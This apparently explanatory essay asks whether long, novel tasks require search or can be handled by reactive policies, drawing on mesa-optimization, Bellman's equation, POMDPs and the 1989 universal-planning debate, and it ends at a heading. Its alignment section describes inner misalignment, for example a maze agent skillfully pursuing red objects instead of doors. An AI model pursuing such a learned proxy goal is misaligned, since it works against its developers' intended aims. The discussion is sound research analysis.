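# Do long, novel action sequences require search? The case against reactive policies

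## What is the argument that long tasks require search?

In artificial intelligence, a *policy* is a rule that determines the next action of an agent, such as a chess program, a robot or a person, from its current input. Some policies go straight from input to action, as when a driver brakes on seeing the brake lights ahead come on. Others compare several courses of action by estimating where each would lead, then pick the best. According to one argument in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act on the aims their developers intend, a policy that never makes such comparisons cannot handle long and unfamiliar tasks. If that is right, any system that can handle them contains a process that searches for ways to achieve a goal, and its developers need to know what that goal is.

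Suppose a courier has to bring a parcel from a depot to an address across town. At each junction she has three possible actions: turn left, turn right or go straight on. The *state* is a description of everything in the present situation that is relevant to what can happen next. Here it includes the junction she has reached, the way she is facing, the address on the parcel and today's roadworks. The *horizon*, written $T$, is the number of actions in the task. If her route passes thirty junctions, $T = 30$.

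Her policy might be *reactive*, meaning that it computes each action directly from the current input, with a fixed amount of computation and no comparison of alternative futures. For example, she might always take the street that points most nearly at the address. A reactive policy can also be a list of *cached responses*, such as turning left at the church and right at the bank. A cached response is an action that training or design fixed beforehand and that the agent retrieves when the situation occurs. She could instead use *search*, which means generating candidate actions or plans at run time, evaluating them against an objective and choosing among them. In the van, she could trace several routes on a map, estimate the driving time of each and take the quickest. *Run-time computation* is the work an agent does while acting, which includes her effort with the map but not the years she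 spent learning the town.

### The argument in numbered steps

1. A long task admits exponentially many action sequences. With $b$ actions open at every step there are $b^T$ of them. Three options at thirty junctions make $3^{30}$, about 206 trillion.
2. Training covers few of these. A courier who drives ten different routes a day for thirty years gets through about 110,000, or one for every two billion sequences.
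3. Stored responses fail on the rest.
4. So a learner that succeeds on long, new tasks must choose its actions by search.

The sequences at issue have *combinatorial novelty*, meaning that they combine familiar elements in a new way. The courier knows every junction in town but has never driven this particular sequence of turns.

Premise 1 is arithmetic. Premise 2 is nearly so, at least for the simplest way of training a policy, *behavior cloning*, in which the policy learns to predict an expert's action from recorded states: the recordings contain only what experts happened to do. (Most of the 206 trillion sequences lead nowhere anyone wants to go, so the raw count exaggerates. The number of tasks that call for different sequences would be a fairer figure, but it can still be enormous.)

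The argument's first problem is premise 3. It is nearly a tautology if "stored response" means an entry in a table, because a table has no output for a case that nobody entered. But a reactive policy can also be a trained network, which computes an output for any input, including inputs that never came up in training, and the output may be right. It may be right by *interpolation*, acting well in a new case because the case is close to training cases, or by *compositional generalization*, acting well in a new case because the case combines known parts in a new way. The step to search in line 4 follows only if both fail on long tasks.

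A standard textbook argument has the same gap. Russell and Norvig, in the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, consider an agent that looks up its action in a table with one row for every possible history of inputs. If $P$ is the set of possible inputs at a single moment and the agent receives $T$ of them in its lifetime, the table needs $\sum_{t=1}^{T} |P|^t$ rows. For chess that is at least $10^{150}$, while the observable universe contains fewer than $10^{80}$ atoms. No agent could store the table or learn all its entries from experience. But Russell and Norvig conclude only that a smallish program has to replace the table. In their own example, a five-line program for Newton's method replaced the printed table of square roots. The program improves a guess a few times, without weighing alternative futures. In 1989, planning researchers debated a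 claim similar to premise 3, about whether a *universal plan*, a function from every possible situation to an action, could ever be small enough to build.

### Optimization power and the chess prediction

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) contains the fullest statement of the argument in the alignment literature. Hubinger and colleagues present it as a hypothesis about what training will tend to produce. They count the different situations a model has to deal with rather than action sequences, so a task's length matters only to the extent that it increases the number of those situations.

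Hubinger and colleagues define an *optimizer* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly within the system. Behavior alone does not determine whether something is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no algorithm; the person who designed it did the optimizing. In machine learning, the training procedure is an optimizer, which they call the *base optimizer*. It is usually gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights little by little to improve its score. If the trained network itself searches for outputs that score well on an objective it represents internally, it is a *mesa-optimizer* (they chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because this optimizer is one level below the base optimizer).

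They suppose that good performance always takes some minimum amount of selection, no matter who or what does the selecting. They measure selection in bits, one for each time the optimizer halves the space of possibilities. The measure builds on Yudkowsky (2008), *Measuring Optimization Power*, which defines the number of bits as the base-two logarithm of one over the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. If one in every 1,024 turn sequences would deliver the parcel at least as fast as the courier did, her route took 10 bits. Singling out one sequence among 206 trillion takes about 47.5 bits.

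These bits can come from the choice of a finely tuned model during training, or from the model's choice of actions at run time. Yudkowsky had similarly remarked that the programmers of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue optimized once, whereas the program has to optimize afresh in every game.

Whether it takes less computation to work out good actions during training or while the model runs depends on the task. Simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a model trained on it doesn't need to search. And since developers spend far more computation on training a model than on running it, Hubinger and colleagues expected most models of 2019 to be bundles of tuned heuristics. They thought Go, chess and shogi were different, because the best programs for those games combined learned heuristics with Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written procedure that explores many continuations from the current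 position to find out which moves turn out well. A plain deep Q-network instead estimates the value of each available move directly. They predicted that if someone managed to train one to play chess well, it "plausibly would have to learn to internally perform something like a tree search".

A footnote adds "assuming reasonable computational constraints". The prediction needs this condition because, with unlimited memory, a program could play perfect chess from a table of the best move in every position. Chess was fairly weak evidence for the argument in 2019. Adding search to a network had produced the strongest player then known, but that did not rule out a bigger network playing very well without search. Researchers have since tested this by building chess networks that don't search.

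They expect search in these games for a reason that applies beyond chess. A model that searches has to find a good action only for the current position, while training has to find heuristics that work in every position the model might meet. A searching model can also adapt its actions to a new situation as it arises, whereas training can only change the model afterwards.

### The toy model

Hubinger and colleagues turn this into a small model. An environment contains $N$ different instances ($N$ towns, say), and each one requires a completely distinct policy. The base optimizer then settles on

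$$x^* = \operatorname{arg\,max}_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

where

- $P$ is the total optimization power of training, in bits, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps;
- $x$ is the optimization power, also in bits, that the trained model applies at run time in each instance;
- $f(x)$ is the part of $P$ that training has to spend to get a model capable of $x$ bits of run-time search;
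- $x^*$ is the value of $x$ that gives each instance the most bits in total ("arg max" means "the argument at which the expression is largest").

Training uses $f(x)$ bits to provide the ability to search, which leaves $P - f(x)$ bits for tuning the policy directly. Those remaining bits are divided by $N$ because they must be spread over all $N$ instances. The second $x$ is not divided by $N$, since a search at run time applies entirely to the current instance. Training has only $P$ bits in total, so $P - f(x)$ cannot be negative.

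Now put in some numbers. Let $P = 1000$ bits and $f(x) = 50x$, so that each bit of run-time search costs 50 bits of training and the whole budget buys at most 20. Each instance then receives:

| Number of instances $N$ | No run-time search ($x = 0$) | Whole budget spent on search ($x = 20$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 bits | 20 bits |
| 50 | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 20 bits |

With ten instances, direct tuning is clearly best. With a thousand, it comes to one bit per instance, and $x = 20$ is best. The total is linear in $x$, so values of $x$ in between give totals in between.

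The switch happens at $N = 50$, which is the amount of training needed for one bit of search, and does not depend on $P$. If the training budget is multiplied by a thousand, every number in the table grows by the same factor, but the switch stays at 50. So, on the model's assumptions, more training does not remove the pull toward search.

The all-or-nothing choice, however, is an artifact of making $f(x)$ a straight line. With $f(x) = 2.5x^2$, 20 bits still require 1,000, but the first few bits require much less. Even with ten instances, it is then best to use a little search, 2 bits, for a total of 101. The model supports a shift toward search as the number of instances grows, which is weaker than the "must" in line 4 of the argument. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions".

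The most questionable assumption is that every instance needs a completely distinct policy. This is the model's version of premise 3, and the result depends on it. Suppose the thousand instances fall into ten families and one policy serves a whole family. Training then divides its bits by ten, and the answer is again no search, with 100 bits for each instance, even though the tasks are as long and as numerous as before. For the courier, a rule like "follow the signs to the district, then the house numbers" would work in many towns, and bits used to refine it would help in all of them. The paper grants in a footnote that $N$ is somewhat vague, since one can chunk an environment into instances at several levels, and an environment with constant large features and random details has no obvious $N$. This concession is bigger than its place in a footnote suggests, because most realistic environments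 are roughly of that sort.

The argument also assumes, less visibly, that $f(x)$ does not grow with $N$, because optimization is a general procedure that looks much the same in every environment. The paper claims only that $f(x)$ is "relatively independent" of the environment. This is reasonable for chess, where the rules stay fixed from game to game, but less so for a courier in a strange town without a map. She can't compare routes until she knows where the streets go, and if every instance has its own streets, the argument must also account for learning them.

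### The maze

Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument for search that doesn't depend on diversity. Training tends to favor simple models, and a search routine can be much simpler than the behavior it produces. Their example is a network that must output a path through a maze. A general method for finding a path through any maze has a shorter description than a list of every turn in a long solution. So training that selects for short descriptions might produce a general path-finder, even if the network trained on only one maze.

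If each junction has three options, writing out a path takes about 1.58 bits per junction. A path-finding program of 300 characters, at 8 bits each, takes 2,400 bits, so the program is shorter than the written-out path once there are more than roughly 1,500 junctions.

The shortest program that solves a task may not use search. "Keep your right hand on the wall" is shorter than any path-finding program, and it leads from entrance to exit in every maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary. The walker may take an unnecessary detour, but she never compares possible routes. A preference for short programs favors general rules, and search is only one kind of general rule. Search has an advantage when the task requires a shortest path, or when the maze has loops that make wall-following fail.

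The strength of this pressure in real networks is a separate question. Hubinger and colleagues describe two extremes. A model that learns the output for each input separately, as in a table, will never be a mesa-optimizer, while a procedure that looks for the shortest program that solves a task might well find one. Gradient descent on a neural network lies somewhere between. They add that a penalty on running time would work against search, since it rewards a model for having its heuristics ready beforehand.

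### Direct and amortised optimization

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge draws nearly the same distinction using terms from statistics. *Direct* optimization computes a response to each situation as it arises. Given a state $s$, it returns the action with the highest score $R(s, a)$, where the score comes from looking ahead. Monte Carlo tree search is the standard example. In *amortised* optimization, training fits a function $f_\phi$ (a network with weights $\phi$) to a large set of situations and good responses, and the agent then evaluates $f_\phi(s)$ instead of solving each problem afresh. It is called amortised because collecting the examples and fitting the function takes a lot of work, but each later use takes little, so the initial work is spread over all of them.

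In this report's terms, direct optimization is search. Amortised optimization trains a function to map situations to responses, which normally yields a reactive policy. But the trained function can itself contain a direct optimizer, called a mesa-optimizer, because for some problems searching for a solution is the best way to produce the right response.

With enough computation, a direct optimizer can also produce behavior arbitrarily far from anything it has done before. Given the rules of chess and a great deal of time, it needs no example games. An amortised optimizer would have to train on millions of games, and its performance in an unfamiliar position would depend entirely on how well its learned function generalizes. Millidge thinks current networks almost certainly cannot generalize arbitrarily far from their training data. This is premise 3 stated as a matter of degree, since it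 implies that stored competence extends only a limited distance beyond the training data.

The four-step argument leaves out that direct optimization also struggles with long tasks. A searcher faces the same $b^T$ sequences of premise 1 as a table does, and can't trace all 206 trillion routes on a map. Millidge says the usual remedy is to have an amortised policy propose promising actions and an amortised value estimate replace the later steps of the search, as in the Go program AlphaGo. In a reply to a commenter, Millidge adds that planning far ahead without feedback works badly because small prediction errors grow until the forecast is worthless, so practical systems plan again at every step. If exponential growth favors anything, it is therefore a mixture of search and stored competence rather than search alone. Millidge expects such a mixture in advanced AI and finds it in people, who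 act on habit in familiar tasks and plan when a task is new and they have the energy for it.

### Why the conclusion matters for alignment

A model that searches ranks its candidates by an objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this the *mesa-objective* and distinguish it from the *base objective*, by which training ranked the models. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever training found that led to good scores in the training environment. Two different objectives can lead to equally good scores there.

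In their illustration, an agent learns to navigate mazes with a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. The agent then enters mazes with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors. It may go to the doors, or it may navigate skillfully to the red objects. The second outcome worries alignment researchers more than plain incompetence would, because the agent is using its navigation ability to pursue the wrong goal. Getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective is the *inner alignment* problem.

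Hubinger and colleagues allow that developers might avoid the problem by preventing mesa-optimizers from arising at all, for instance by training many narrow systems instead of a general one. Whether this is practical depends partly on whether long tasks require search. If reactive policies can handle long, new tasks, developers can do without learned search and lose little. Otherwise, systems without search will fail at the work people most want from them, and competition will push developers toward systems that search.

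Two qualifications apply even if the four steps hold. First, the search need not be inside the network. Engineers can write the search procedure themselves, as they did for Go and chess, and Hubinger and colleagues note that this might reduce the benefit of learning another one. "Long tasks require search" is therefore a weaker claim than "long tasks produce mesa-optimizers". Second, the link between search and dangerous goals is uncertain. Hubinger and colleagues ultimately worry about a system that pushes the world in a coherent but unsafe direction, and they assume that search gives a system enough structure to do that. They call the assumption reasonable, but they say in the same footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

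## Does the number of possible action sequences matter to a policy that sees the state?

A policy gives one action for each state and doesn't contain the action sequences that the four-step argument counts. When the courier reaches the church, she needs to know which way to turn there, not which of the 206 trillion possible turn sequences her route will follow. Suppose the town has 2,000 junctions and she can arrive at each from four directions. For one address, on a day without roadworks, a complete policy has 8,000 entries, whether her route passes thirty junctions or three hundred.

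This helps only if good single decisions produce a good route. In the 1950s, the mathematician Richard Bellman worked out when they do.

### Why a best action in every state gives a best sequence

The condition concerns how the state is described. A description has the *Markov property* if, once the agent knows the present state, knowing the past as well would not improve its predictions. In the notation of Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*,

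$$\Pr(S^{t+1} \mid S^t, S^{t-1}, \dots, S^0) = \Pr(S^{t+1} \mid S^t)$$

where $S^t$ is the state after $t$ steps. When an agent is choosing actions, the same has to hold for each action it might take. Littman (1996), in *Algorithms for Sequential Decision Making*, remarks that most physicists would grant this about the universe. It is easy to violate in practice, though, because it depends on what the description includes. If the courier's description of her situation leaves out the roadworks, it lacks the property until she adds them.

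Now let $R(s)$ be the reward for being in state $s$, and let $V_t(s)$ be the highest total reward an agent in $s$ can expect with $t$ actions left. If actions themselves cost nothing, *Bellman's optimality equation* is

$$V_t(s) = R(s) + \max_a \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{t-1}(s'), \qquad V_0(s) = R(s)$$

The sum averages over the states $s'$ that action $a$ might lead to. A designer can use the equation to build a policy backwards from the end of the task:

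1. With no actions left there is nothing to decide, so $V_0$ is just the reward of the final state.
2. With one action left, the designer compares the actions available in each state by the average reward of the states they lead to, and notes the best.
3. Suppose the designer already has the correct values, and the best actions, for $t-1$ remaining actions. Any course of $t$ actions consists of a first action and a continuation from wherever that action leads. By the Markov property, the worth of the continuation depends only on the state $s'$ where it starts. No continuation can earn more than $V_{t-1}(s')$ on average, and the actions already noted earn exactly that.
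4. So the best first action is the one with the highest average $V_{t-1}(s')$. The designer notes it for every state and goes on to $t+1$.

The resulting policy accounts for later steps. If the only bridge is behind the courier, the values are higher on the bridge side, so the best action at her junction is to drive away from the address.

Boutilier and colleagues give an example with an office robot. Mail is waiting, someone has asked for coffee, and the robot is carrying neither. Picking things up and delivering mail always succeed, but delivering coffee succeeds only 30% of the time. The robot earns 1 at every stage when no mail is waiting and 3 at every stage when no coffee request is open. With two actions left, picking up the mail is worth 1 and getting coffee 0.9, so the robot should pick up the mail. With three left, getting coffee is worth 2.43 and picking up the mail 2, because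 there is time for a second attempt to deliver the coffee.

With a fixed deadline, the best action can depend on how much time remains, so the table needs an entry for every combination of a state and a number of remaining actions. For $|S|$ states and a horizon of $T$ actions, that is $|S| \times T$ entries, which grows linearly with the horizon, not exponentially. If the task has no fixed end and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a constant factor, one entry per state is enough.

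The designer compares futures only while filling in the table. Afterwards the agent just looks up actions, so its policy is reactive. Bellman's result guarantees that such a policy exists, but a learner that has seen only a fraction of the states may not find it.

### A grid and a puzzle

An agent starts in one corner of a 10 by 10 grid and can move up, down, left or right to reach a goal in the opposite corner. The shortest route takes 18 moves. There are $4^{18}$ sequences of that length, about 69 billion, and 48,620 of them end at the goal. The policy is a table of 100 entries, one for each square. Counting outward from the goal gives each square's distance from it in moves, and the square's entry is a move that reduces that distance. On a 20 by 20 grid, the shortest route takes 38 moves, the number of sequences of that length rises to about $7.6 \times 10^{22}$, and the table grows to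 400 entries.

Such a table can also produce sequences that nobody has carried out. Suppose two couriers' recorded routes to the same address cross at a church, and a policy trained on both learns to take the second courier's turn there. A van that starts on the first route will leave the church on the second. Nobody has driven that whole sequence before, although every state along it appears in the recorded routes. This combinatorial novelty requires neither search nor any special ability to generalize.

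The Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that researchers have also used to test language models, has far longer solutions. It has three pegs and $n$ disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to a particular other peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. All the other disks must move to the spare peg before the largest can move, and then move back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives $2^n - 1$ moves for $n$ disks. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and since nearly every position allows three moves, there are roughly $10^{488}$ sequences of that length.

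A short rule generates the whole solution:

- On odd-numbered moves, move the smallest disk to the next peg, always going around the pegs in the same direction.
- On even-numbered moves, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone.

(If the number of disks is odd, the smallest disk goes to the goal peg first; if it is even, to the spare peg.)

This rule depends on whether the current move is odd or even, but a slightly longer one uses only the positions of the disks. It checks the disks from largest to smallest, starting with the goal peg as the "wanted" peg. If a disk is already on the wanted peg, the rule moves on to the next disk. If not, it records the move that would bring the disk there, and the third peg becomes the wanted peg for the next disk. After the smallest disk has been checked, the last recorded move is carried out. With ten disks, this takes ten checks per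 move and works from all 59,049 legal positions, including any that result from someone rearranging the disks partway through.

So a task may not require search even if it is very long and a mistake at any step can be serious. But the puzzle is unusually regular, and mathematicians found the rule by studying that regularity, so it gives no reason to expect equally short rules for other long tasks.

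### Acting blind and looking after every step

The number of possible sequences does matter to an agent that stores whole sequences. Littman reserves the word "plan" for this kind of policy, in which the agent carries out a fixed series of actions "with its eyes closed". At the other extreme, an agent examines the entire state before each action. Littman notes that planning researchers had called this kind of policy a universal plan.

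In a fully predictable world with a known starting state, an agent doesn't need to observe the state as it acts, because a fixed sequence of actions works as well as any policy. Boutilier and colleagues point out that early planning research usually assumed such a world. A policy has an advantage once actions can fail. If their office robot moves successfully nine times out of ten and otherwise stays where it is, a fixed plan of 18 moves on the 10 by 10 grid reaches the goal only if all 18 succeed, which happens about 15% of the time. An agent that uses the table always gets there eventually, after 20 moves on average, because a failed move leaves it in a square that has its own entry. To do as well with stored sequences, the designer would have to prepare one for every pattern of failures.

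The first three premises are therefore a good argument against a library of memorized routes, but not yet against a policy that sees the state.

### Where the exponential growth returns

If the grid has locked doors and twenty scattered keys that open them, the best move in a square also depends on which keys the agent is holding. Each key is either held or not, so there are $2^{20}$ combinations, and the table grows from 100 entries to about 105 million. With forty keys it has about 110 trillion entries, which is close to the number of turn sequences that made the courier's task look hopeless.

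In general, $k$ independent yes-or-no facts describe $2^k$ states. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, accept that the state is enough for choosing the best action, but add that writing down a universal plan is often impractical for exactly this reason. (The policy itself may still be small, since a rule can be much shorter than the table it replaces, as it is in the Towers of Hanoi.)

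The number of states a policy must distinguish grows with the number of facts that can vary and that matter to the choice, not with the number of actions. A corridor a million steps long has a million states, but the sensible action is the same in all of them. Twenty keys, each either held or not, multiply the number of states by about a million, even on a short walk.

Still, longer tasks often involve more varied states, because actions have lasting effects. A builder's tenth decision depends on what the first nine put in place. In the extreme case, every action leaves a permanent mark and the order of the marks matters. When someone types a text using 26 letters, the state includes the whole text so far, so there are $26^T$ possible states after $T$ letters. That is as many states as sequences, so seeing the state doesn't reduce the count. For tasks like this, premise 1 is about right.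 It can still help that many different texts call for the same next letter, but a policy that treats those texts alike is already generalizing.

Having many possible goals multiplies the number of entries again. In Bellman's equation, the goal enters through $R$, so a new goal can change the best action in every state. If any of the 100 squares may be the destination, the plain grid needs 10,000 entries and the grid with twenty keys needs about 10.5 billion. The courier's 8,000 entries become 80 million in a town with 10,000 addresses. If a goal can be any set of squares to visit, the grid has $2^{100}$ possible goals, or about $10^{30}$.

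### When the agent doesn't see the whole state

So far we have assumed that the agent sees everything relevant, but often it doesn't. Suppose the courier passed a sign five junctions ago saying that the bridge was closed. Nothing at her current junction shows this, and which turn she should take depends on whether she saw the sign. Her policy now has to use her *history*, which is all her observations and actions so far.

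A table of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. Littman represents such a policy as a tree that starts with an action and then branches for every observation that might follow, with another action on each branch. With $Z$ possible observations, a tree for $T$ steps can have about $Z^T$ nodes, which is about a billion for two observations and thirty steps. Russell and Norvig's lookup table was enormous for the same reason, because an agent might need a row for every history if it had no other reliable way to know the state.

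Even here, exponential growth isn't inevitable. Littman proves that if actions and observations are predictable, and the agent is unsure only about the state it started in, the best tree has at most $T \times |S|$ nodes. Under a given policy, each starting state always produces the same observations, so it belongs to only one branch at a given depth, and there can't be more useful branches than starting states. On a grid with 100 states, thirty steps need at most 3,000 nodes. The tree reaches full exponential growth only if the agent is uncertain about the state and keeps running into new chance events.

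A policy is called *memoryless* if it ignores the agent's history and acts on the present observation alone. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives a very small example of how badly such a policy can perform. There are two states, which look identical to the agent, and two actions. In each state, one action earns a payoff $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action loses $R$ and leaves the agent where it is. The action that earns $R$ in one state loses $R$ in the other.

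A policy that always takes the same action earns $R$ at most once and then loses $R$ forever. Suppose $R = 1$ and each payoff counts for 0.9 times as much as it would have one step earlier. The totals are then:

| Policy | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state and acts optimally | $R$ at every step | 10 |
| Alternates between the two actions | At worst, $-R$ once and then $R$ at every step | 8 |
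| Tosses a fair coin at every step | 0 on average | 0 |
| Always takes the same action | At best, $R$ once and then $-R$ at every step | −8 |

The gaps between the rows grow in proportion to $R$, so the loss from confusing just two states has no upper limit.

This result supports memory more than it supports search. A searching agent that saw only the present observation would do no better, because the two actions would always look equally good to it. The alternating policy recovers most of the loss without comparing actions, and it only has to remember its last action. If the designer adds that action to the input, "do the opposite of last time" becomes an ordinary reactive policy. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) uses the more general fact that any policy with a finite memory is equivalent to a memoryless policy on an enlarged state. However, each remembered bit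 doubles the number of possible inputs, just as each key did on the grid.

A more thorough remedy is to replace the history with a *belief state*, the probability the agent should assign to each possible state given everything it has observed. Belief states have the Markov property, so Bellman's equation applies to them. But there are infinitely many probability distributions over even two states, so a table can't list them all.

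Littman also showed in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it in reasonable time for every large problem. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore cite this result in their survey *Reinforcement Learning* and add that even the best such policy can do very poorly. In their example of an agent trying to reach a printer, every deterministic memoryless policy takes infinitely many steps on average, because a policy that chooses the wrong action in a place that looks like another will choose it again on every visit.

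These are worst cases, and memoryless policies can do much better on typical problems. In 60% of the test problems in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022), the gap between the best memoryless policy and the best history-dependent one was no more than 20%. *Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies* used a grid world with 46 states but only 30 different observations. A good memoryless policy existed, but a learner that updated only its latest step ended up with a policy that worked only within seven steps of the goal. Learners that also gave credit to earlier steps found the best memoryless policy.

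### The argument restated

The premises need new wording if they are to apply to policies that see the state or remember their history:

1. A long task can present a learner with exponentially many combinations of state, goal and relevant history.
2. Training covers few of these combinations.
3. A policy that doesn't search fails on the rest.

The conclusion stays the same, but premise 1 no longer follows from arithmetic alone. It holds for typing a text and for the grid with forty keys but fails for the plain grid, so anyone who uses the argument has to show that their task is like the first two. Premise 3 is now about unfamiliar inputs rather than unfamiliar sequences, so testing it requires inputs that are new in some respect that matters to the choice of action. If a policy completes a new sequence, but every state along the way occurred in training with the same goal, its success is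 not evidence against premise 3.

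## Does a very large number of states require a very large policy?

In the Towers of Hanoi, one short rule replaces a table of every position. Four consecutive articles in *AI Magazine* Vol. 10 No. 4 (1989) address whether such savings are normal or a lucky exception. The dispute began with a proposal for controlling robots.

### Universal plans

A classical planning program worked out a series of actions from one starting state to one final state. Such a plan is of little use to a robot if something interferes halfway. Engineers could program reactions to interference by hand, but Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed that a planner could produce them automatically. His planner receives only a goal condition, with no information about where the robot will start or what will happen on the way, so it has to specify a reaction for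 each anticipated situation. Schoppers described the result, a universal plan, as a compact representation of every classical plan.

In his benchmark problem, a robot arm has to stack block A on B and B on C while a mischievous baby flattens towers, snatches blocks out of the robot's hand and throws them at the robot. In a later patent, *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method*, Schoppers explains that the plan is a tree of goals. To get A onto B, the arm must lower A, which works only if nothing is on B, the hand is holding A and the hand is over B. Each condition has its own branch, with the action that brings it about. Further rules order the goals so that B goes onto C before A goes onto B, because the hand can lift only one block at a time.

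At run time, the program reads its sensors, follows the tree down to an unmet condition it can do something about, acts on it, and reads the sensors again. If the baby snatches A, the condition "the hand is holding A" becomes false, and the program goes back to picking A up. All the planning happened beforehand, so a universal plan is a reactive policy.

### Ginsberg's counting argument

In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg objected that such a plan would usually be too big to build, even if computing it beforehand took no effort. His definition requires every action in the plan to be primitive, meaning that the agent can carry it out immediately, which rules out an entry such as "stop and think".

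He takes the plan to be a circuit of logic gates, each with two inputs and one output. The agent has $n$ yes-or-no sensors and $a$ actuators, one for each primitive action. He assumes that every combination of sensor readings can occur, and that the readings are enough to determine the right action. The count then goes as follows:

1. With $n$ sensors, there are $2^n$ situations.
2. In each situation, every actuator is either on or off, which gives $2^a$ possible responses. There are therefore $(2^a)^{2^n}$ universal plans.
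3. To describe a circuit of $g$ gates, the designer first chooses a type for each gate. A gate has four possible input combinations and can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 16 types, and $16^g$ ways to choose.
4. The designer then connects the wires. The gates have $2g$ inputs and there are $a$ actuators, and each of these $2g + a$ connections can come from any of the $g$ gates or $n$ sensors. So there are at most $16^g (g+n)^{2g+a}$ circuits.
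5. Two different plans can't share a circuit. The circuits can cover all the plans only when $g$ is large enough for the number in line 4 to reach the number in line 2, which Ginsberg puts at the order of $2^n$ gates.

Take ten sensors and one actuator. There are $2^{1024}$ plans but at most about $2^{797}$ circuits of 50 gates, so fewer than one plan in $10^{68}$ fits into 50 gates. The two numbers meet at about 62 gates. More sensors push the meeting point up quickly:

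| Sensors | Situations | Gates needed for a typical plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 62 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 31,000 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 15 billion |

These figures are somewhat below $2^n$, but each extra sensor nearly doubles them. Settling for roughly the right action doesn't help much, because even a circuit that only has to decide whether to act has $a = 1$, the value used in the table.

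The counting argument applies only to a *typical* plan. The plans people actually want could be among the rare small ones, and Ginsberg grants that this is possible in principle, since a sensor might happen to report "you should take action 1 now". But he thinks that anyone who relies on this possibility should argue for it, and that Schoppers hadn't done so. He also offers three examples to suggest that useful plans are large.

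### The fruitcake, the queen and the baby

A robot has nine lettered blocks and must stack them to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can form 9! = 362,880 single stacks, and there are more arrangements with several stacks. Ginsberg considers it impractical to specify an action for each arrangement. Nils Nilsson had built a universal plan for this goal, but only by adding sensors designed for it. One sensor measured how much of the word was already stacked, and another identified which block had to move first to uncover a given block. Ginsberg found it "hardly surprising" that a plan existed with such help. His complaint is fair, because the sensors did most of the computation expected of the policy.

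His chess example is harder to answer. Moving one piece by one square may completely change the best move, so he sees no reason to expect that a reasonable number of gates could encode the right move for every position. A human player can plan an attack on the opponent's queen assuming it will retreat, and think again if it doesn't, but a universal plan has to contain a reply to every response, good or bad.

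Ginsberg uses the baby to try to turn Schoppers's own problem against him. Suppose that whenever the robot goes to get the second block, the baby moves the first one. A robot that reacts only to where the blocks are will put the first block back, over and over. A person would soon try carrying both blocks together, taking the second one over first, or locking the baby in the bathroom. Many facts, including whose baby it is, determine which of these is sensible.

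The version of the problem in Schoppers' patent rules the bathroom out, because the robot may not touch the baby and can't keep anything out of the baby's reach. These rules deal with the bathroom example, but they also remove the options that would make the right action depend on many facts. The plan may therefore be small only because the problem is small.

### Arbitrary and structured functions

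Ginsberg had extended his criticism to Pengi, David Chapman and Phil Agre's program for playing a video game. In *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), Chapman replied that the count applies to *arbitrary* functions in general, not just those from sensors to actions. An arbitrary function's output for one input gives no information about its output for any other. He argued that the same count would prove that vision is impossible because it takes exponentially many gates in the number of pixels, and that business data processing takes exponential work in the number of records.

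For pictures of 10 by 10 black or white pixels, Ginsberg's formula implies that a typical yes-or-no function needs about $7 \times 10^{27}$ gates. But the function "is any pixel black?" needs only 99, enough to combine the 100 inputs two at a time. This function is *structured*, meaning that its outputs follow a regularity that a circuit can exploit. Chapman expects the function that maps situations to actions to be structured too, because the rules of a domain make many inputs impossible and a system can sort the rest, with little computation, into classes whose members call for the same treatment.

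Ginsberg himself asks whether the count also proves that planning is impossible, since a computer running a planning program is a collection of gates too. He answers that people seem to solve planning problems by "figuring out what to do", and that a machine might do the same as long as the environment is predictable. Chapman quotes this condition in reply, because a predictable environment is exactly what a small reactive system needs.

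This seems right, and it weakens the counting argument considerably. If a planning program of modest size finds the right action in every situation, then the program is itself a short description of the function from situations to right actions, so that function isn't arbitrary. Counting functions therefore can't favor search over reactive policies. The two may still differ in time, because a planner can run for as long as a problem requires, whereas Ginsberg's circuits respond at once. Jonsson and Backstrom later proved in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, some structured problems have no policy that is both small and fast.

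Chapman's other reply concerns memory, which he calls "state." A universal plan responds only to the current sensor readings, while Pengi's visual system stores information from one moment to the next. He cites John Tsotsos's result that vision with no memory and no limits on the possible inputs would take exponentially many gates, but that a small amount of memory reduces the number to one proportional to the number of pixels. Chapman therefore denies that Pengi is "reactive." But a policy that uses memory can still be reactive if the remembered facts count as inputs, as with the alternating policy above.

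### How Blockhead makes the cake

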